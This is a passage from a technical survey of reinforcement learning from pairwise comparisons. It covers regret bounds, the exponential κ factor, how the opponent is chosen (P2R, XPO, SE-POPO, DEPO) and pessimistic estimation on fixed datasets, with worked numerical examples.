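Total regret grows as √T, apart from logarithms, so quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the total regret and halves the average loss per round. The main term, κd√T, gets one factor of √d from the radius β and another from the number of directions in which the ellipsoid has to shrink. Even with numerical rewards, no algorithm can avoid regret of order d√T on linear problems in the worst case, so κ is the factor with the most room for improvement. The α term adds roughly BWd√T to account for the randomness of individual episodes.

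The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, because the learner already knows the dynamics and has only d weights to find. The episode length H does not appear explicitly either, but Pacchiano and colleagues note that B accounts for it, since the features of a longer episode can add up to a longer vector. κ grows exponentially with B. If each step can add 0.5 to the gap, four-step episodes have a largest gap of 2 and κ = 9.5, while 20-step episodes have a largest gap of 10 and κ = 22,000. With κ = 22,000 and only two features, the bound exceeds the worst possible regret for at least the first 900 million rounds.

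The abstract of *Dueling RL* gives a different result, of order SHd ln(T/δ)√T, and the version Pacchiano and colleagues published at the AISTATS conference in 2023 repeats it. This expression leaves out κ and includes factors S and H that are not in Theorem 1. S, which also appears in parts of the proofs, may be an old name for W. A remark after the theorem has √κ in place of κ, but it omits the κd√T term that follows from the definition of β.

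### Unknown dynamics

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't calculate φ(π) exactly. It estimates those probabilities from how often each action in each state has led to each next state, then uses the estimates to calculate every policy's average features.

LPbRL gives each state-action pair an allowance for uncertainty about the dynamics, proportional to 1/√N up to a maximum, where N is the number of times it has tried that pair. A policy's total allowance is the expected sum of these allowances over an episode. A policy now survives if it could be the best given the uncertainty about both the weights and the dynamics, and the learner runs the two surviving policies with the greatest combined uncertainty. It may therefore run a policy only because it reaches rarely seen states.

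Theorem 2 bounds the regret, with S states, A actions and probability at least 1 − 15δ, by the order of

κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2) S√(AdT).

The first term again comes from learning the preferences, and the other two come from learning the dynamics. In the thermostat task, with 20 temperatures, two actions, four steps and two features, the dynamics terms come to about 330√(dT), ignoring constants and logarithms. The preference term is about 13√(dT) for a largest gap of 2 and 31,000√(dT) for a gap of 10. So preferences are much harder to learn than the dynamics when gaps are large, but easier when gaps are small. The abstract omits κ from this bound too.

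Both theorems are stated in terms of episodes and don't cover computing time. The learner has to compare each policy with every other policy to find out whether it survives, then search through all pairs of survivors. Pacchiano and colleagues give no practical procedure for this and report no experiments.

### One label per episode

The treatment of unknown dynamics comes from *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021). In that paper, the learner runs one policy at a time and receives only a success or failure label at the end of each episode, such as whether a robot folded a pile of clothes properly. The probability of success is σ(w\*·φ(τ)). The formula for a comparison is the same, except that the difference between the two trajectories' features replaces φ(τ).

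Chatterji and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows as √N over N episodes, with a factor of √κ instead of κ, but it also grows as d^3.5 in the number of features d. They measure regret in lost successes, whereas regret for LPbRL is measured in lost score, and this changes which policy is best. Suppose an agent can gamble on its last step, gaining or losing 3 points with equal probability. The gamble doesn't change its average score, but it raises the chance of success from 2% to 13% if the score so far is −4, and lowers it from 98% to 87% if the score is +4. To maximize successes, the agent should gamble only when it is behind, so it needs to keep track of its score even if the score is a plain sum over steps.

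They also have a version that runs in polynomial time. It requires features that add up over steps, and an environment where, for any unit-length vector of weights, some policy can produce a substantial average score. The learner first builds a mixture of exploratory policies, then returns to it with probability 1/t^(1/3) in episode t. This exploration raises the regret from order √N to order N^(2/3). The method doesn't transfer directly to comparisons, because LPbRL's learner never gets feedback on a single episode by itself.

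### Confidence sets that follow the curve

LPbRL uses an older kind of confidence set than the one Faury and colleagues had introduced the year before. They studied logistic bandits, a simpler problem in which the learner picks one action per round and receives a reward of 1 with probability σ(w\*·x) and 0 otherwise, where x now holds the action's features. Their standard example is a recommended link that a user may or may not click. If one user in a thousand clicks, κ is about 1,000.

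Earlier analyses used the steepest slope of the logistic curve in one part of the proof and the flattest in another, although the two occur at different gaps. Faury and colleagues weight each observation by the slope at its own gap:

H(w) = λI + Σₗ σ′(w·xₗ) xₗxₗᵀ

A hundred comparisons of near-ties add a weight of 25 to this matrix, and a hundred comparisons at a gap of 5 add 0.66. The older ellipsoid gives each set a weight of 100, then multiplies it by the worst-case κ. If the largest gap is 5, both weights fall to 0.66, so the near-ties lose almost all of their value. The new region is no longer an ellipsoid, because its boundary depends on the slope at each candidate w.

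| Method | Regret bound, without logarithms | With κ = 1,000, d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | κd√T | 10,000,000 |
| Logistic-UCB-1 | √κ d√T | 320,000 |
| Logistic-UCB-2 | d√T + κd² | 110,000 |

Faury and colleagues developed Logistic-UCB-1 and Logistic-UCB-2. The first figure in the last column is useless as a guarantee, since a learner can't lose more than a million clicks in a million rounds. In the bound for Logistic-UCB-2, κ appears only in a term that hardly grows with T.

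Later papers improved on this. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, attribute regret of order √(T/κ), which falls as κ rises, to a line of work that includes *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) and *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2022). *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) removes the non-convex optimisation from Faury and colleagues' approach, making the algorithm practical to compute.

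We can't simply use these results to replace κ in LPbRL's bound. Where the logistic curve is flat, a bandit learner has trouble estimating the weights, but its mistakes add little regret because they hardly change the probability of a reward. LPbRL's regret is measured in score, so a policy whose score is 10 points too low adds 10 points of regret, however flat the curve is there.

A different advantage of comparisons is that, as learning proceeds, both options in a pair approach the best one, so their gap approaches zero, where the logistic curve is steepest. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use this in GINOP, an algorithm for pairs of fixed items such as films or search results. Earlier algorithms for linear scores had regret of order κd√T, the same as LPbRL's main term. GINOP's leading term is of order √T, and κ appears only in a lower-order term. They conclude that preferences are statistically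 as efficient as direct rewards. The result also covers scores that are not linear in known features.

GINOP's confidence set contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a chosen margin of the maximum. Suppose 100 people compare the same pair, and we keep every reward gap whose log-likelihood is within 3 of the maximum. If the answers split evenly, the gap must lie between −0.49 and 0.49. If all 100 people prefer the same item, any gap above 3.5 remains possible. The set's width therefore depends on how informative the answers are, whereas the older ellipsoid, with κ = 22,000, would have a half-width in the thousands in both cases. GINOP's proof requires a margin much larger than 3, however. When rewards range from −5 to 5, the margin is at least 660 times a logarithm, so a guaranteed set of the same width would need hundreds of times as many answers.

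In GINOP's setting an item has a fixed score, but episodes from one policy can have very different rewards. In the gamble where a win gives 11 and a loss gives −10, two episodes from the same policy can differ by 21. Even a learner that has found the best policy will keep getting such lopsided comparisons, which contain almost no information about the size of the gap. The local set of Faury and colleagues would still be valid, since it holds for any sequence of feature differences. But the argument that late comparisons are near-ties would fail, and the regret proof would need another way to remove κ. Some later algorithms for episodes avoid exponential dependence on the range of rewards by choosing the opponent differently.

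### Learning from outcomes alone

LPbRL also requires the score to be linear in given features. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its learner has a set of candidate reward functions and a set of candidate value functions, which predict future return. Both kinds of function can be neural networks. After each episode, the learner receives one noisy number whose average is the return.

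The number of episodes the algorithm needs depends on coverability, C. For any fixed distribution over state-action pairs, we can find the largest ratio, across all policies and pairs, of the probability that a policy visits a pair to the probability of that pair under the distribution. C is the smallest value this largest ratio can take over all choices of distribution. A task with S states and A actions has C of at most SA, which is 40 for the thermostat, but C can be small even when the number of states is infinite. To find a policy within ε of the best, the algorithm needs on the order of CdH³/ε² episodes, where d now measures the size of the collections of candidate functions.

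In each round, the learner chooses a reward function and a value function that together predict a high return from the start, fit the observed outcomes, and are consistent from one step to the next. It then runs one episode for each h from 1 to H, following the corresponding policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest.

The learner must choose the two functions together. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that first fits a reward model and then explores optimistically using that model can get stuck. An error in the model may keep the learner in situations that never produce the data needed to correct the error, and in the worst case no number of episodes is enough.

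The same approach works for BTL comparisons. One episode in each pair follows the new policy for h steps, and the other follows the reference policy throughout. The learner fits the labels with the logistic loss and looks for a large predicted advantage over the reference policy, because comparisons only reveal differences. The required number of episodes depends on C, H and ε as before, but the theorem's bound omits a constant that depends on how sharply the labeller distinguishes returns. Because returns lie between 0 and 1 here, this sharpness determines the largest gap, and the constant probably plays the role of κ.

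Like LPbRL, the general algorithm involves an optimisation that nobody knows how to carry out efficiently. Chen and colleagues have a simpler version for numerical outcomes in environments without randomness. In these environments, the reward for a step equals the value of the chosen action minus the value of the next state, so the learner can use a single value function as the reward model too and fit it directly to the outcomes.

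Learning from feedback at the end of an episode can also take exponentially more episodes than learning from feedback at every step. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks with known dynamics in which the reward at each step depends non-linearly on d unknown weights. If the learner sees the reward after each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough to get within ε of the best policy. If it sees only the total, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with d, even to get within 0.1 of the best policy.

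A sum of rewards can hide information. Let z measure how closely an action points in an unknown direction, and suppose the first reward is z and the second is minus the smaller of z and 0.9. The total is 0 unless z exceeds 0.9. The first reward alone would soon reveal the direction, but in many dimensions a random action is very unlikely to point close enough to it, so almost every total is 0. Labels that compare totals would also be coin tosses for almost every pair.

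This does not contradict LPbRL's bound, in which regret grows only linearly with d, ignoring κ and the other constants. LPbRL assumes that the total score is linear in the known features, so every comparison with a new feature difference gives some information about the weights. In the hard tasks, each step's reward has a simple form, but the total is flat almost everywhere.

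## Large reward gaps and the choice of opponent: P2R and SE-POPO

LPbRL's bound contains κ because comparisons between episodes with very different scores give the learner little information. The gap depends on both episodes, and the learner can choose one of them, the opponent. Suppose two candidate episodes have returns of 10 and 8. Against an opponent with a return of 0, they win with probabilities 0.99995 and 0.99966. Against an opponent with a return of 8, they win with probabilities 0.88 and 0.5. Each candidate needs about 18,000 comparisons with the weak opponent for the difference in win rates to reach twice its standard error, but only about 10 with the strong one. An opponent with a return of 18 would be as uninformative as the weak one, because both candidates would almost always lose.

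### P2R: reward labels on request

The practical advantage of a weak opponent is that the learner can get one immediately and keep it. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses a single opponent throughout. Its Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) lets an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which expects numerical rewards, learn from comparisons. Whenever the algorithm needs the return of an episode τ, P2R supplies an estimate of G(τ) − G(τ0), where the opponent τ0 is an episode that a random policy produced at the start. Subtracting G(τ0) from every return doesn't change which policy is best.

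P2R keeps a confidence set of reward functions and handles each request in one of three ways:

- If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
- If all the functions in the set agree on G(τ) − G(τ0) to within a tolerance, it uses the value from any of them, without asking the human.
- Otherwise it asks for m comparisons of τ with τ0 and converts the observed win rate into a difference in return. Under the BTL rule, 73 wins out of 100 give a label of about 1. P2R then drops the reward functions that fit the collected labels badly.

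P2R has to query at most d episodes, where d is the eluder dimension of the candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of episodes in which no episode's label is determined by the labels of those before it. For rewards that are linear in known features, d is roughly the number of features.

Suppose the underlying algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best in C episodes, even if every label is wrong by up to g. With P2R it needs the same C episodes and, ignoring logarithms, on the order of d²κ²/g² comparisons. The number of comparisons does not depend on C, so the algorithm can run many more episodes without giving the human more work. Learning the whole reward function in advance would instead require good data from everywhere that matters, and Wang and colleagues point out that collecting it is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

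The factor κ² is about 26 if returns differ by at most 1, and about 490 million if they can differ by 10. The square comes from Hoeffding's inequality, as in Drago and colleagues' analysis. P2R also works with comparisons of single steps, which keep the gaps small, but in Christiano and colleagues' tests with synthetic labels, single frames gave much worse results than clips. Wang and colleagues also have a more specialised algorithm that depends less on d, but it still has the fixed opponent and the factor κ².

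Every label compares an episode with τ0, so the labels are all on one scale. But an episode from a random policy is usually poor, so the comparisons become less informative as the learner improves. When the learner has to choose between episodes with returns of 10 and 8, both beat τ0 almost every time.

### The exponential factor in language-model training

The same problem arises when developers train a language model on comparisons of its own new responses. Here a response is a whole episode with a single score G(τ), and R_max is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduced the XPO algorithm for this setting. XPO draws one response from the current model and the other from the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference training.

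XPO extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward network. DPO relies on the fact that the model π with the best balance between reward and the penalty for drifting from the reference model π_ref satisfies

G(τ) = β ln(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) + a constant for each prompt.

The model's own probabilities therefore imply a difference in reward between any two responses, and DPO fits these differences to the labels by maximum likelihood. With β = 0.1, a response's implied reward rises by 1 when the response becomes e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely.

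DPO by itself may never sample a good response that the reference model rarely produces. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two possible responses in which online DPO can stay much worse than the best policy for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 for β = 0.01. XPO adds a term that lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, so that the model samples others.

XPO's error bound contains the factor e^(2R_max). Because the error shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of comparisons, the number needed to reach a given error grows as e^(4R_max), a factor of about 485 million when R_max = 5. Xie and colleagues called exponential dependence on the reward range "an intrinsic feature" of the Bradley-Terry model and noted that all earlier guarantees had it too.

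Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that an algorithm can avoid this exponential factor, answering an open question they credit to Xie and colleagues. They trace the factor to a step in earlier proofs that converts errors in predicted win rates into errors in reward. This step divides by the slope of the logistic curve, which is only 0.000045 at a reward gap of 10. They argue that the weakness lies in algorithms that use a weak opponent, and not just in the proofs, because a model that always wins learns little about how to improve. However, they do not prove a lower bound for such algorithms.

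Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current model, an obvious remedy, can prevent adequate exploration when β is small. Suppose the learner overrates every response in a family by 5 points. If both responses in every pair belong to that family, the error cancels and no comparison reveals it. Comparisons with a fixed opponent from outside the family would reveal it. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore keeps its opponent fixed for a while and then replaces it with a better one.

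### A bonus for predicted wins

Within each interval, SE-POPO runs a routine called POPO. In every round, the current model and the opponent each answer a prompt, and the labeller picks the better response. POPO then looks for the model π that maximises

Σ ln σ(D(τ⁺, τ⁻)) + αW(π), where D(τ, τ′) = β ln(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) − β ln(π(τ′)/π_ref(τ′)).

The first term is the DPO log-likelihood, summed over all comparisons so far. W(π) is the average of σ(D(τ, τ′)) when τ comes from π and τ′ from the opponent, so it is the win rate that π predicts for itself. The weight α sets the strength of the bonus. Among models that fit the labels about equally well, POPO favors one with a high predicted win rate. LPbRL uses the same optimism, but applies it to scores instead of win rates.

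Earlier algorithms gave a bonus for high predicted reward. Such a bonus favours a response that might be worth 20 over one known to be worth 10, even if the opponent is worth 0 and would lose to both. The win-rate bonus levels off, since a response that already wins 95% of the time can gain at most another 5 percentage points.

Some reward bonuses may not encourage exploration. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) study a bonus equal to the highest penalised reward that any policy could get, and prove that under the usual penalty it leaves the resulting policies unchanged. The learner can increase this bonus without limit by adding a larger and larger constant to every response's reward, but this changes neither the likelihood of the labels nor the best policy. It doesn't change predicted win rates either, so the learner can't increase W(π)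 this way.

POPO's regret is the best policy's win rate against the opponent minus the learner's, summed over T rounds. Chen and colleagues prove that it grows as √(dT), ignoring logarithms and a term that vanishes for small β. R_max does not appear. (Their printed formula for α is the reciprocal of the one the proof needs. The weight should grow as √T.)

### From win rates back to reward

A small loss in win rate can still mean a large loss in reward. In the opening example, choosing the response worth 8 over the one worth 10 costs only 0.0003 in win rate against the weak opponent. Lemma 4.1 of Chen and colleagues rules this out when the opponent is good enough. Let τ\* be the best response, τ the learner's and τ′ the opponent's. If τ is at most 1 point better than τ′, then

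G(τ\*) − G(τ) ≤ 20 R_max [P(τ\* beats τ′) − P(τ beats τ′)].

The proof starts from the fact that τ wins at most σ(1) ≈ 73% of the time, while τ\*, as the best response, wins at least 50%. If τ\* wins more than 80% or τ wins less than 45%, the win rates differ by at least 0.05, so the right-hand side is at least R_max, the most reward that can be lost. Otherwise, both responses have rewards within 1.5 of the opponent's, where the logistic curve has a slope of at least 0.149, so the loss of reward is at most 6.7 times the loss in win rate. Some dependence on R_max is unavoidable, because win rates can differ by at most 1 while rewards can differ by R_max.

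With R_max = 10, the factor is 200. Against the opponent worth 8, the lemma limits the loss to 200 × 0.38 = 76, which is correct but far above the actual loss of 2. Against the opponent worth 0, the same formula would give a limit of 0.06, which is below the actual loss. The lemma doesn't apply in that case because the learner's response is 8 points ahead of the opponent.

SE-POPO gets a good enough opponent by running POPO repeatedly. The reference model is the first opponent, and the policy from each interval becomes the opponent in the next. In the table below, the reference model's response has a reward of 0, the best response has a reward of 10, and the learner gets within 0.05 of the best response's win rate in every interval.

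| Interval | Opponent's reward | Best response's win rate | Learner's win rate | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99995 | 0.950 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 0.984 | 0.934 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 0.814 | 0.764 | 9.7 |

To reach 9.7 against the original opponent, the learner would have to get within 0.000016 of the best win rate, a target about 3,000 times as strict. The proof relies on an improvement of only one point per interval, so it uses R_max intervals, rounded up.

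Ignoring logarithms in the other quantities, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best after on the order of

d R_max⁷ ln(N/δ)/ε²

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed probability of failure. The seventh power comes from several steps. The lemma contributes one factor of R_max to the error. Errors can add up over R_max intervals, which contributes another, and a response that is still far from the best can lose up to R_max, which contributes a third. An error proportional to R_max³/√T requires T to grow as R_max⁶, and there are R_max intervals of T rounds each. For R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is ten million, while XPO's e^(4R_max) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Both figures leave out constants, so they show how the bounds grow and not how many labels a developer would need.

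The theorem assumes that every win probability is linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. But under the BTL model, if rewards are linear in a few features, win probabilities are not linear in those features, because the logistic function is nonlinear. The d in this bound may therefore be much larger than the number of features that determine the reward. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues replace d with a more general measure of complexity.

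### Experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for three iterations, using a reward model in place of human labellers. The first two columns of results show win rates according to the same reward model. AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench are public chat-model tests that use other judges.

| Method | Held-out prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 score | MT-Bench score |
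|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37% | 91.30% | 36.10 | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.01% | 91.80% | 38.23 | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33% | 92.42% | 40.12 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO came first in every column, but its lead over XPO in the first two is less than a point. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2.0 is larger, although Chen and colleagues had also used AlpacaEval to choose the bonus weights for both methods. SE-POPO scored highest on four of nine academic tests. Its responses were about 4% longer than those of iterative DPO, probably because the bonus favours longer text.

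These results provide little evidence about replacing the opponent at intervals, because in the code all three methods drew both responses from the latest model and differed only in the bonus. Generating new responses to estimate W(π) was too slow, so Chen and colleagues used a simpler bonus that lowers the probability of the opponent's responses. They also set the bonus to zero in the third iteration.

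A separate experiment did vary the opponent, using iterative DPO without a bonus. After three iterations, the average reward was −0.02 for the model trained against its own responses and −2.63 for the model trained against the reference model's responses. (Judging by the text and the main results, the printed table swaps these two numbers.) Their win rates against the starting model were much closer, at 91.24% and 89.44%. The logistic curve would lead us to expect this, because both models beat the starting model so often that a higher reward barely raises the win rate.

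### Exploring where past comparisons are sparse

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (May 2026) added a measure of uncertainty to POPO's bonus in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their algorithm, DEPO, describes each response by 512 numbers taken from the language model's internal state. It records the differences between compared responses in a matrix like LPbRL's V. The bonus replaces σ(D) with σ(D + b), where b is larger for pairs that differ in ways earlier comparisons rarely covered.

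DEPO's regret bound improves when the comparisons cover many directions in this feature space. But the bound again contains a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range, because the theoretical size of b depends on the flattest part of the logistic curve. And it applies to win rates rather than rewards. SE-POPO's guarantee is therefore still better for large reward gaps.

In experiments with the same set-up as Chen and colleagues', DEPO won 74.1% of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 73.2% for POPO, each with a margin of error of about half a point. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DEPO scored 41.6 and POPO 40.1. Zhang and colleagues also trained a coding model on preference labels that favoured whichever program passed more automatic tests. On medium-difficulty problems, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 18.8% with DEPO and to 15.0% with POPO.

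It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the uncertainty measure. To save time, Zhang and colleagues evaluate the bonus only on stored responses, for which b is a fixed number. At their default setting, b is typically 0.02, which changes a response's influence on training by at most about 2% in the objective as printed.

They also compared opponents, and training against the current model again gave higher rewards than training against the reference model. However, their average rewards for the reference opponent, −4.09 after two iterations and −2.63 after three, are identical to those Chen and colleagues reported for a different algorithm, so the result may not be independent confirmation.

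### Finding the best response without measuring the gaps

Drago and colleagues' algorithm has to measure large reward gaps, which takes many comparisons. SE-POPO has a different goal, so its bound can still be polynomial. If one response is worth 0 and another 10, a single comparison almost always shows which is better. Finding out whether the gap is 10 or 12 is much harder, because the worse response would win only about five of 100,000 comparisons if the gap is 10, and probably one or none if it is 12.

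SE-POPO needs only the first kind of information. In the four-interval example, the learner moves from a response worth 0 to one worth 9.7 without determining how far apart they are. With a few more intervals, it would do just as well starting from an opponent worth −10. Its reward estimates for poor responses can remain badly wrong, which would matter to anyone reusing the reward in a new environment.

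This works because a language model can choose its response directly, and the response has a fixed score. When chance affects the outcome, the best policy may depend on the size of a large gap. In the earlier gamble, the agent should take the risk if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. The only other outcomes, the safe result and the loss, are both too far from the win for an easy comparison, so the learner has to measure a gap of about 10.

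## Fixed datasets: when the most likely reward gives a bad policy

SE-POPO can recover from a badly wrong initial reward estimate because it keeps collecting comparisons. If the model overrates a response, it soon produces that response, and the labeller rejects it. A learner with a fixed dataset never gets this correction. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, with a fixed dataset, the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward converges to the true reward in one sense, but the policy that maximises the estimate can remain bad however large the dataset grows.

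### Where the estimate converges

Zhu and colleagues start with single responses to a prompt. Like Pacchiano and colleagues, they assume that a response's score is w\*·φ, with known features φ and d unknown weights w\*. Let xᵢ be the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i, and let

D = λI + (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Apart from scaling, this is the matrix that shapes LPbRL's confidence ellipsoid. If the learner knows a limit on the length of w\* and λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the MLE ŵ satisfies

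‖ŵ − w\*‖_D ≤ β, where β = cκ √((d + ln(1/δ))/n)

and c is a constant. (As in Pacchiano and colleagues' paper, the printed formula for κ allows for only half of the largest possible gap. The proof uses the whole gap.)

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. But this norm weights an error in each direction by how much the compared responses differed in that direction, so an error about something the comparisons barely tested adds little to it.

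### One lucky win

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question plainly, in detail or in verse. The true rewards are 0, 0.1 and −1 respectively, but the learner is given only the bounds −2 and 2 on each reward. The dataset has 10,000 comparisons of plain answers with detailed ones and one comparison of a plain answer with verse. We fix the reward of a plain answer at 0.

The 10,000 comparisons give an estimated reward for detail of 0.1, give or take 0.02. Verse wins its only comparison with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. If it wins, it has no losses in the data, so its MLE is the highest value allowed, 2. The policy that maximises the estimated reward then answers everything in verse and loses 1.1 points each time. Averaged over possible datasets, the loss is about 0.27 × 1.1 = 0.3, and another million comparisons of plain and detailed answers would not reduce it.

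The convergence theorem still holds here. The estimate for verse is off by 3, but verse appears in one comparison out of 10,001, so this error contributes only 3/√10,001 = 0.03 to the norm.

Zhu and colleagues' own counterexample has four actions, and the best one appears in no comparison. All but one of the comparisons measure the value of a good feature, which the best action has. The remaining comparison tests a bad feature. If the bad feature wins, the policy picks an action that has it and loses at least 1 point. They state that the average loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, although the written proof covers only n above 500. In their simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the estimate also converged in the norm while the policy stayed bad. They connect this with overoptimisation in language models, where the true reward first rises and then falls as training pushes up the estimated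 reward.

Nearly every step in a dataset of episodes is like the verse answer. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never visits the same state twice. Xu, Zhu and colleagues proved in *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) that if no state-action pair repeats and rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the best-fitting table of rewards gives +1 to every step of each winning episode and −1 to every step of each losing one. A reward network avoids this extreme only because it has to give similar rewards to similar steps.

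### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to distrust high estimates that rest on little data. Their pessimistic MLE has three steps:

1. Fit ŵ and build a confidence set of all the allowed weights w with ‖w − ŵ‖_D ≤ β.
2. Score each policy by the lowest average reward that any weights in the set give it.
3. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Write φ(π) for the average features of policy π's responses. If we ignore the limit on the length of w, the score is

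(φ(π) − v)·ŵ − β ‖φ(π) − v‖_D⁻¹,

the estimated reward minus a penalty for uncertainty. The vector v holds the features of a reference response. If every response shares some feature, no comparison can measure that feature's weight, and without v the uncertainty about it would swamp every policy's score. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

In the chatbot example, the reference is a plain answer and β = 5/√n. The theorem's β contains κ and would be larger. Suppose verse won its comparison and the estimate for detail is 0.1 regardless of the dataset's size.

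| Answer | Estimated reward | Worst reward, n ≈ 100 | Worst reward, n ≈ 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| Verse | 2 | −2 | −2 |

With 100 comparisons, the learner chooses the safer, plain answer and loses 0.1 in reward. With 10,000, it has enough evidence to choose the detailed answer. It never chooses verse, because the penalty of 5 on verse doesn't shrink as the other comparisons accumulate.

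With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy loses at most

2β ‖φ(π\*) − v‖_D⁻¹

compared with the best policy π\*. The second factor measures coverage, meaning how well the data test what distinguishes the best policy from the reference. For detailed answers it is about 1, and for verse it would be about 100. So the data have to cover only the best policy, whereas the plain MLE can fail because of any poorly covered response, however bad. If verse had really been the best answer, the guarantee would have been worthless, since the permitted loss would be 10.

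Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order Λ√(d/n) in the worst case when the coverage factor is at most Λ. This lower bound matches the pessimistic MLE's dependence on coverage, features and data, but it doesn't show that the factor κ is necessary, because the rewards in the hard cases stay within a small fixed range.

With neural networks, nobody can search the confidence set exactly. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model as a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data are likely to cover. Xu and colleagues instead apply pessimism in the reinforcement-learning stage. They give the extreme +1 and −1 labels to existing algorithms that avoid actions missing from the data. On simulated control tasks, this often did about as well as training on the true rewards and generally beat fitting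 a reward network first. Extreme reward estimates may therefore do little harm if the policy stays close to the data.

### Covering an episode

To compare whole episodes that start from the same state, Zhu and colleagues sum each episode's features over its steps and take xᵢ to be the difference between the sums. The MLE converges in the corresponding norm. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the pessimistic policy has the same guarantee as before, except that φ(π\*) is now the expected total features. As with LPbRL, κ grows exponentially with the number of steps H.

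Coverage also becomes harder, and Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, doesn't need linear features. It builds a likelihood-based confidence set like GINOP's, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case lead over a reference set of episodes. If the reference is the dataset's own behaviour, the new policy is, with high probability, at least as good as that behaviour. Compared with any target policy, its loss is at most of order

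κ √(C_traj ln(N/δ)/n),

where N measures the number of candidate rewards. C_traj is the largest ratio, over all episodes, between an episode's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. A smaller number can sometimes replace C_traj when the candidate rewards are restricted, as with linear features.

Theories of learning from step rewards usually need only C_step, the same ratio for a single state and action at a given step. Suppose the data come from flipping a coin between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always takes the first action. Each of its actions appears half the time, so C_step = 2. Its whole episode appears once in 2²⁰ attempts, so C_traj is about a million. (Zhan and colleagues state that C_traj can be as large as C_step to the power H. The example in their proof goes further, with an infinite C_traj, because the target's episode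 never appears in the data.)

They then prove that a small C_step is not enough, even if the return is a plain sum of step rewards. In a two-step version of their example, the agent chooses X or Y at each step. Half the episodes in the data are X then Y, and the other half are Y then X.

| Episode | In the data? | Return if X gives 1 and Y gives 0 | Return if Y gives 1 and X gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
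| X, Y | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Y, X | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| X, X | No | 2 | 0 |
| Y, Y | No | 0 | 2 |

Each action appears half the time at each step, so C_step is 2. But both observed episodes return 1 under either reward, so every comparison has a 50% chance of going either way, and the learner can't tell whether to play X twice or Y twice. Whatever it does, it loses at least 1 point on average under one of the two rewards. Exact numerical returns would not help, since they would all be 1. Observing the reward for a single step would be enough to determine which action to play.

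Zhan and colleagues also prove that the unavoidable error can scale as √(C_traj/n). The hard case in their proof gives a special score to one complete sequence of actions. This scoring rule is not a sum of step rewards when episodes have two or more steps, so the theorem leaves open whether learning with additive rewards always requires this much coverage.

### When single steps are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that C_step is enough after all under certain assumptions. The main one is that a single Markov policy, which chooses each action based only on the current state, produced the data. The paper compares process supervision, which gives a reward for every step, with outcome supervision, which gives only the total reward.

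Zhan and colleagues' example violates this assumption. It has only one state, but the second action always differs from the first, so whatever produced the data must have used the first action to choose the second. A Markov policy that chose X half the time at each step would also produce the trajectories X, X and Y, Y. If X is the rewarded action, a BTL labeller would prefer X, X to Y, Y 88% of the time, and these comparisons would remove the ambiguity.

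The general proof considers the error in each estimated step reward. Fitting the labels makes the sum of these errors small on most episodes in the data, but the sum must also be small on a new policy's episodes.

- Take a state that the data visit often. In Markov data, what happens after this state doesn't depend on how the episode reached it. If the error after the state varied much between continuations, the total error would vary too, and the fit would be poor. So the later errors must add up to nearly the same number for every continuation. Likewise, the earlier errors must add up to nearly the same number for every route into the state.
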